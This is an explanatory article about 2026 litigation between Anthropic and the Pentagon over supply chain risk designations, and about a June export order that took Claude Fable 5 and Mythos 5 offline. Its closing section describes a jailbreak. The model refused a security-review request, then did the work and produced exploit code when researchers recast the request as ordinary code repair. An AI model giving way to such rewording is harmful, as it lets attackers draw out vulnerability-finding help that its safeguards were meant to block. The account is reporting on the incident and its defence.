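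The Pentagon also broke its own regulation, which requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, assessed it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. He said reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. It could fairly easily avoid this mistake next time by rewriting the regulation, since Congress has dropped the requirement from the statute.

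The government called these errors harmless, arguing that Hegseth was committed to his decision and that Congress had not asked for more information. Judge Lin held that a procedural error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

Anthropic won its due process claim for a related reason. The Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. Judge Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless there was an emergency, the Pentagon had to notify Anthropic, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing.

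The government said the chance to seek reconsideration afterwards was enough. It also cited Anthropic's growing revenue as a sign that the label had done no damage, but Judge Lin gave little weight to revenue earned while her injunction protected the company. She also found no emergency, because the Pentagon had used Claude under the same restrictions for more than a year and planned to take six months to remove it. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic correct the mistake about its access to deployed models before Hegseth acted on it.

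Judge Lin limited this part of the ruling, saying the Pentagon could often use Section 3252 without advance notice, for example in an emergency or against foreign actors who have no due process rights.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

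The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech, but argued that a position in a contract negotiation is not speech. Judge Lin held that Anthropic had joined a public debate about how the government should use AI, and that its speech was still protected even though the same subject was under negotiation.

The judge relied heavily on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and he cited its behavior in the press as one reason the risk had grown. The memorandum is especially damaging because it was the Pentagon's only analysis of the risk.

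The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. The timing gives this argument some support. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly rejected the terms. The threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted them, and Hegseth acted when the deadline passed. That sequence is consistent with punishment for either the refusal or the publicity.

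Judge Lin gave two main reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The measures also went much further than a failed negotiation would explain, since the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude.

The government's explanation had also changed. In March its lawyers said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the terms. By the summer they said the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

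The government also invoked *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case that gives it more freedom to respond to its employees' speech. Courts have extended that freedom to its dealings with contractors. Judge Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from doing business with one another, which goes well beyond choosing a contractor. She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*, since it had shown no security need for such broad measures.

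This reasoning depends partly on judging Trump's instruction, Hegseth's ban and the formal designation together, which the government's lawyer accepted was the right approach. Taken alone, the designation looks more like a purchasing decision, and a higher court that considered it separately might defer more to the Pentagon.

At the final hearing on July 30, Judge Lin tested how far the government's argument went by asking whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, live blog).

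### What the ruling set aside

| Claim | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Retaliation, under the First Amendment | Anthropic won against every agency that had acted on the measures |
| Lack of due process, under the Fifth Amendment | Anthropic won against the same agencies |
| Unlawful and unreasoned decisions by Hegseth and the Pentagon, under the APA | Anthropic won |
| Unlawful orders to stop using Claude, under another part of the APA | Anthropic won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, and lost against five |
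| Presidential action without legal authority | The government won |

Judge Lin held that the eight other agencies, including the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, had issued final orders to carry out the president's unlawful instruction. She rejected their argument that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping." The Commerce Department, NASA and three others won on that claim because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision, but they lost on the constitutional claims. Four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing to carry out the measures and won on every claim.

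Anthropic lost its claim about the president's authority because it had cited the relevant purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The loss made little practical difference, since the president's instruction violated the First and Fifth Amendments and Judge Lin could still stop agencies from following it.

The government asked the judge to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural, whereas Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. She ruled that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have both the designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. She also denied the government a seven-day delay because it had complied with the March injunction for five months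 without identifying any harm.

Section 3252 itself remains in force, and the Pentagon may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Judge Lin's ruling did not affect the Section 4713 designation, which still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

### The appeal

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a notice of appeal against the March injunction on April 2. The department did not ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, for an emergency order suspending the injunction. On April 22 the department moved to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, because the two cases raised overlapping issues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic agreed to the pause, and the appeal was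 still on hold when Judge Lin issued her final ruling.

That appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, which a final judgment normally replaces. To overturn the August ruling, the government would need to appeal the final judgment as well, generally within 60 days.

The government's best Ninth Circuit precedent on the retaliation claim is probably *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, decided earlier in 2026. The judges found that hostile remarks in talking points issued alongside an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate national security basis and the president would have issued it anyway. Judge Lin distinguished that case, reasoning that Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the measures themselves and that the government had shown no legitimate security reason for such sweeping bans.

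## Why did the D.C. Circuit uphold the other designation?

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 supply chain act as covering any supplier that might make its product withhold something the government wants, whatever the supplier's reasons. On that reading, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the act to stop people who tamper with products by deception.

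### What Section 4713 allows

Before 2026 the government had made little public use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* mentions a single case, from 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis AG. Under one part of the act, a council of agencies can recommend excluding a supplier. Hegseth used Section 4713, which lets any agency head act alone on that agency's purchases. It applies to information technology generally, whereas Section 3252 applies only to national security systems.

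The definition of supply chain risk applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" its design, production, operation or maintenance. The aim or effect must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information it holds. Because the definition says "any person," an American company can qualify as easily as a foreign spy agency. Section 3252 is narrower, with "adversary" in place of "any person" and "subvert" in place of the first "manipulate."

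The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* ordinarily requires several steps before an agency head can exclude a supplier. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first state in a joint recommendation that a purchase carries a significant supply chain risk. The agency must then notify the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. Only then can the agency head decide, in writing, that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

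In an emergency, the agency may exclude the supplier before giving notice if the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. It must still give notice and hear the supplier's answer as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth relied on this exception, so Anthropic learned of the designation only after he had signed it.

A supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit. The official text on govinfo, the government's publishing service, rules out any other review, including bid protests. The case therefore starts in an appeals court, whose judges work mainly from the agency's record. Because other review is barred, Judge Lin's August ruling in California could not apply to the Section 4713 designation.

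### The refusal to suspend the designation

Anthropic filed its petition on March 9 and two days later asked for a stay, which would have suspended the designation during the case. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao denied the stay on April 8, but did not say that the Pentagon was right. In a passage that NTD quoted, they wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions," among them how Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk and when a security need is urgent.

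The judges based their decision on which side a mistaken ruling would hurt more. Anthropic might lose money, while a stay would have meant "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, and set the argument for May 19.

At that hearing, Katsas and Rao, both appointed by President Trump, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson was much more critical of the government. Emil Michael's memorandum had accused Anthropic of bad motives, but she said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

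The Pentagon continued to consider Anthropic's objections while the case was before the court. On March 19 it had sent the company a supplemental notice and supporting materials, and Anthropic had replied. On June 3, Hegseth refused to change his decision. Anthropic then filed what Foretek called a protective petition against the refusal, in case the court treated it as a separate decision. The judges combined the two petitions and accepted further written arguments until August. Hegseth's refusal became important to the majority's ruling on notice.

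### What it means to "manipulate" a product

The majority's interpretation rests on the ordinary meanings of two verbs. To "manipulate" is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to "deny" is to "decline to grant or allow." Neither meaning requires secrecy or ill will. Under this interpretation, a company that designs its model to decline certain requests is covered because it controls the design to deny a function. The quoted definitions come from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

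Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the act to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company without ties to any of them. Judge Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions," but held that its intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the passage.

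This reading has some merit. The word "maliciously" appears only once in the definition, where it describes introducing an unwanted function. If every verb on the list already implied malice, Congress would not have needed to add the word there. "Extract data" does not obviously require a bad motive either. A supplier's good intentions also don't help a commander whose software refuses an order, and the America First Policy Institute made a similar argument in its brief for the government.

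The two dictionary meanings are too broad. Every software company arranges and controls the design of its products, and nearly every product declines to do something. An email program that blocks dangerous attachments would fit the definition. The "safety layer" that OpenAI apparently kept in its own deal with the Pentagon would also seem to fit, if it stops the model from answering some requests.

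Even on the majority's reading, the agency can exclude these products only if it decides that the risk is significant, that national security requires an exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough. But the agency head makes those judgments, and the majority held that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses national security. The majority's reading therefore leaves the limits on the power much more to the official's own judgment, and much less to the definition, than Anthropic's reading would.

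### The evidence against Claude

The majority adopted a definition that did not require a motive, so it needed much less evidence than it would have needed to support Michael's accusations. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk.

The main evidence was Anthropic's own description of how it makes Claude. The company has blocked Claude from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which it calls a constitution, covering values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality." The D.C. Circuit set out these statements in some detail. They helped the government because Anthropic could hardly claim to shape Claude's values and deny that it shapes what Claude will do.

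Anthropic answered that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the versions that the Pentagon runs. The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to control a model after delivering it, but was concerned about later versions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber," and each new version arrives with whatever training Anthropic has chosen. This is a fair point about any product that improves every few months, since a military that never updated Claude would avoid the risk but soon have an obsolete model.

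The majority also had evidence about past behavior, including Claude's earlier refusals of requests from government users. Those refusals do not show that Anthropic would train a model to enforce the two restrictions in dispute.

The other piece of evidence was the dispute about a military operation overseas. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, which sells software to the military, and the operation as the January 3 capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The majority relied on it as evidence that the Pentagon had become nervous about depending on Anthropic, which it supports better than it does any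 claim about what the company would do, where it is weak evidence.

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have chosen a milder measure, such as a narrower exclusion. The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. That would be a real burden for a department with so many contractors. But if such a burden is enough to rule out a narrower measure, the requirement that no milder measure be reasonably available would rarely constrain an agency, because it can nearly always point to a similar burden.

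### Notice and the Constitution

The majority held that even if Hegseth should have given Anthropic notice first, the mistake made no difference, so it did not have to decide whether he had properly invoked the emergency exception. Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's materials and argued against them, and Hegseth had rejected its arguments. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge," it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

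This inference is reasonable but not certain. Hegseth had announced on social media on February 27 that his decision was final, and by June he had defended it in two courts. An official has much more to lose by changing his mind after publicly committing to a decision than by considering objections before making one. His refusal in June is therefore imperfect evidence of what he would have done if he had seen Anthropic's reply in February. If a later rejection always excuses a lack of notice, agencies also have less reason to give notice on time.

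The majority did rely on urgency in its due process ruling, holding that it allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic only after the exclusion. The six-month phase-out counts against that urgency, though removing a tool from many systems takes time, and an earlier start lets the work finish earlier.

The First Amendment claim failed on causation. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Hegseth's deadline fits this explanation, but Michael's complaints about publicity fit it less well.

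This part of the ruling is somewhat at odds with the part about Claude's training, since signing the Pentagon's terms would not have changed that training. The two parts fit together best if Anthropic's refusal to sign indicated how it would train future versions, or how it would respond when a user wanted something it disapproved of. That is a prediction about the company's conduct, and its strength depends heavily on how much the judges defer to the Pentagon.

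### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, wrote only about the statute's meaning. If the designation fell outside its definition, the other issues in the case did not matter.

She began with the words around "manipulate." Judges often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Because this list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," she inferred that "otherwise manipulate" covers other acts of the same kind. She read it as requiring "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means."

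In her view, the act's history supported the same conclusion, because Congress was responding to "nefarious actors" who might get inside the government's supply chain. Frazier (2026) takes up this criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind.

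A statute about risk normally covers a supplier that might or might not do harm. But under the majority's definition, Henderson wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. An ordinary licensing term would then be enough to make a company a national security risk.

Her last point was that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She concluded that Congress had not meant the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

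Her argument from the neighboring words is probably her best, although "extract data" fits the pattern less well than the others. Her point about the replacement is a plausible prediction. Hegseth had already required the "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, and the ruling now lets him penalize companies that refuse it.

### A hidden switch and an open refusal

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software for planning supply convoys, and its engineers secretly add an instruction that shuts the program down whenever a convoy heads for a particular country. All three judges would call this a supply chain risk, because the company has sabotaged its product and deceived the Pentagon, which might not find out until its trucks were on the road.

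Suppose a competitor sells similar software under a contract that forbids using it to plan convoys carrying nuclear weapons. The program rejects the cargo codes for those weapons and displays a message explaining why. The Pentagon knows this before it signs.

Under the majority's reading, the competitor also "manipulates" its product so as to "deny" a function, but under Henderson's it does not, because it has deceived nobody. The difference matters because the statute lets an agency act without advance notice. That makes sense against a saboteur, who might use the warning to hide the evidence or strike early. It makes less sense against a company that states its restriction in the contract, since the Pentagon can refuse the contract and buy from someone else.

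The majority's view is strongest for subcontracts. The Pentagon may never see the license between an aircraft maker and the company that supplies its planning software, so a restriction the supplier stated openly to the aircraft maker could still surprise an officer. Section 4713 solves this problem by letting the Pentagon bar the supplier from its contractors' work. But the Pentagon could also require contractors to disclose such restrictions, without calling anyone a security risk.

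Some cases fall between these two. If the competitor removed the technical lock and kept only the contract term, the program would plan any convoy it was given, and the company could sue over a breach but not prevent it. Even the majority's definition might not cover that, because nothing in the product has changed. If the company openly threatened to disable the software in the middle of a war, the threat would fit poorly with Henderson's emphasis on deception, though it might still count as "sabotage."

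Anthropic's position has elements of several of these. Its two disputed restrictions were stated openly and existed only in the contract. The company built other restrictions into Claude and will train future versions. The majority focused on the training and the future versions, while Henderson focused on the openness.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The majority denied that it was contradicting Judge Lin. It said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about Section 3252, but held that they did not control a case under the 2018 act, whose definition it considered broader. The majority was largely right about the definition, but much less so about the rest.

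| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | What mainly explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Openly stated terms are not sabotage or subversion | Controlling what Claude will do is enough, whatever the motive | The statutes' words |
| New versions of Claude | The Pentagon tests them, and nothing suggested Anthropic would tamper with them | Anthropic's training shapes every one of them | Both the words and the view of the facts |
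| Milder measures | Nothing showed which ones Hegseth had considered | He could choose a clean break | The degree of deference |
| Urgency | There was no emergency | The Pentagon needed to act quickly | The view of the facts |
| Motive | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term | The view of the facts, and which measures each court had before it |

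Each court could have reached its result on the definition without rejecting the other's facts. Judge Lin found no concrete reason to suspect sabotage, but if "manipulate" requires no bad motive, that finding does not help Anthropic, which admits that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. The difference in wording was not decisive by itself, however, because Henderson read the broader statute much as Lin had read the narrower one.

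Both statutes allow an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so their different wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed on this point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and wanted some sign that Hegseth had weighed the alternatives. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a practical reason for not going through them one by one.

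The same is true of the constitutional claims. The First and Fifth Amendments apply in the same way whichever statute an agency uses, and the two designations came from the same dispute and were signed on the same day. But Judge Lin also ruled on the president's instruction and on Hegseth's much broader ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 exclusion.

Katsas and Rao also disagreed with Lin about why officials acted, though they considered much of the same evidence. If they had agreed with Lin about the motive, Anthropic would have won in Washington whatever "manipulate" means, because the government may not use even a valid power to punish protected speech. The government therefore needed the statutory wording to win, but the wording alone was not enough.

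### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or, failing that, for a rehearing en banc, by all the court's active judges. It argues that the majority's definition gives the secretary "(and others)" "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The "others" include the heads of civilian agencies, who have the same power. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth didn't give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. It says American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

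Full courts rarely rehear a case merely because a panel may have got it wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that the questions are exceptionally important and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. It also points to the conflict with Judge Lin's decision, but that adds little, because a trial court's decision does not bind an appeals court and she was interpreting a different statute. The importance of the questions is a better ground, because the April order had already called them novel and difficult and the answers affect every company that sells technology to the government.

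Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed in support of a rehearing, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that they argued, among other things, that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, and no government response had appeared by October 14. The lack of a response is little evidence about the merits, because the federal appeals rules bar the other side from answering a rehearing petition unless the court asks it to. Courts ordinarily do not grant rehearing without first asking for a response, so a request would be an encouraging sign for Anthropic, though it would not guarantee a rehearing.

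Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case. He notes that in three major cases since 2018, it reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the judges are willing to step in, but not how many similar requests they turned down. The court has 11 seats, so Anthropic needs six votes if all the judges take part.

The petition was still pending on November 20, and no ruling had emerged by early December. Agreeing to rehear the case would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but it would not suspend the designation. The Pentagon could keep excluding Claude until the full court ruled, unless the judges also granted the stay that the panel refused in April.

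## What did the June 2026 order require, and why did the models go offline for everyone?

The June order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It took effect as soon as the letter arrived, late in the afternoon of Friday, June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Officials had spent the afternoon pressing the company to take Fable 5 down, although the order did not require a shutdown.

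### From the launch to Amazon's warning

Anthropic told the government several times about the planned June 9 release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company has also claimed the government explicitly approved the launch. Anthropic did not legally need permission.

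The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the finding that alarmed the White House came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model and promptly told Anthropic.

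On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-assisted hacking threatens the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon.

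Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites another person who said Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Amazon will not discuss the conversations. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

### The calls of June 12

On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss the model, then tried to reach Dario Amodei. Officials say they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false." A person close to the company said officials first asked for him around noon and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. He then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick.

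The two sides describe that afternoon differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving any details of the threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the ultimatum came in a call at 1 p.m.

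Both accounts could be partly right. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have passed at 2:30, leaving nearly three hours for further argument before the letter arrived. The letter itself allowed no time for compliance, though some later reports said it allowed 90 minutes.

Amodei told the officials that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." Officials had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, about Amazon's findings and believed they had "proof." They were baffled that a man who had compared the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb would keep selling a model with a known weakness.

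Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find some narrow jailbreaks. It planned to keep them narrow, make broad ones hard to produce, and catch misuse through monitoring, for which it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. A developer that withdrew its model after every narrow jailbreak could not keep any model on sale. But officials did not yet agree that this jailbreak was narrow, and they wanted the model offline while they found out.

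### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg published it on June 16. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's earlier report, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* give its main terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 |
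| Places and people | "any destination worldwide," and any foreign person "wherever located" |
| Transfers | Sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States |
| License | An "individually-validated license" before any such transfer; Anthropic had to apply through SNAP-R, the BIS online portal, and mention the letter |
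| Penalties | "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply |
| Duration | Until BIS sends another letter revising or rescinding the requirement |

The letter barely explained why these restrictions were necessary. It cited a regulation on exports that carry "an unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick did not explain how the models might reach those users or what they would do with them. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that he did not mention cybersecurity, though that was the subject of the afternoon's calls.

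The restriction is also much broader than its stated reason. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, as Harvard Law Review notes, but the letter covered every country, including close allies. There are separate legal questions about whether export law allows a restriction this broad and whether using a hosted model is an export.

The lack of reasons was also a practical problem for Anthropic, because the letter explained how to apply for a license but did not indicate what would persuade BIS to grant one. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what criteria he would use to grant a license or lift the requirement, and who in the administration would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether anyone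 had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first.

### "Foreign national" and "foreign person"

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, said the order covered "any foreign national," and most news reports repeated the phrase. But the letter used the legal term "foreign person," which covers a different group.

A Canadian engineer with a green card living in Seattle is a foreign national but, as a lawful permanent resident, not a foreign person, so the order did not require Anthropic to cut her off. Some people described the order as even stricter than Anthropic did. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that it limited the models to US citizens. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)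 reported that Dean Ball, a former White House official, told people to expect to prove their citizenship. Under the order, proof of permanent residence would have been enough.

In other ways the order was broader than Anthropic's description. A company formed in France is a foreign person even if Americans run it. The order also covered transfers abroad to "any destination worldwide", whatever the recipient's nationality. If using a model abroad counts as an export, an American using Fable 5 on a business trip to London might also have needed to be on the license.

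Besides each user's nationality, Anthropic would therefore have needed to know their immigration status, where they were at the time, and where any organization using the account had been formed.

### Why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone

Anthropic said it took the models offline for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show whether a subscriber has a green card. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but a French student in Boston and her American roommate may share one.

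Business customers were even harder to screen. Many of them connect Claude to their own software, which sends requests automatically. If an insurance company in Ohio builds Fable 5 into a program for its claims staff, Anthropic sees the program's requests but doesn't know which employee is behind each one, or whether that employee is on a work visa. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model this way without logging in to it.

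Anthropic could have asked all users for identity documents, as banks do, but it could not have built such a system on a Friday evening. AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) adds that checking nationality while protecting users' privacy would have been hard. Leaving the models on during the checks would have risked criminal penalties. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions," and both models were offline within hours.

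The case for switching off Mythos 5 was a little weaker, since only a small group of organizations known to Anthropic had access. Anthropic might have asked each one to keep its foreign employees from using the model. But many of the organizations had foreign employees and some were themselves foreign, so Anthropic would have had to rely immediately on their assurances. On June 26, the Commerce Department removed this difficulty by naming specific organizations that could use Mythos 5 again.

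Officials do not seem to have regarded the full shutdown as an accident. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes one saying that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. That aim makes more sense for a full shutdown than for a ban on foreign users alone. A jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad, so even if Anthropic had managed to block only foreign users, that would have been a poor remedy.

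Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same night. It said that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people," and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It repeated its view, which it had set out two days earlier, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected to how the government had acted in this case and to the evidence it had used. The company called the order a misunderstanding and sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

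### What the jailbreak did

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and former White House AI czar. He wrote on X on June 13 that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the problem. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was minor, but his main complaint was that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Several anonymous officials also complained that the company had not taken the matter seriously.

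A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Neither side says that Amodei agreed to take the model offline on June 12, so the disagreement is about whether declining to do that amounts to refusing a fix. Ninety minutes was hardly enough time for a technical fix. Over the following two weeks, working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique.

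On June 12, Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request to examine a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, *Redeploying Fable 5* added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the same demonstration.

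Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. After reading it, she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did the job when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs had worked.

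Moussouris argues that defenders need exactly this from AI and that calling it a bypass is wrong. By her own description, though, the model refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it, so they did get past a safeguard. Whether they obtained anything dangerous matters more, and on that point her account supports Anthropic's. She also predicted that any attempt to block the behavior would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless programming requests more often.

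Anthropic chose Moussouris to see the report, so she is not a wholly independent witness, but she is well qualified. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration responded by describing her as a "radical Democrat," which does not address what she said about the report.

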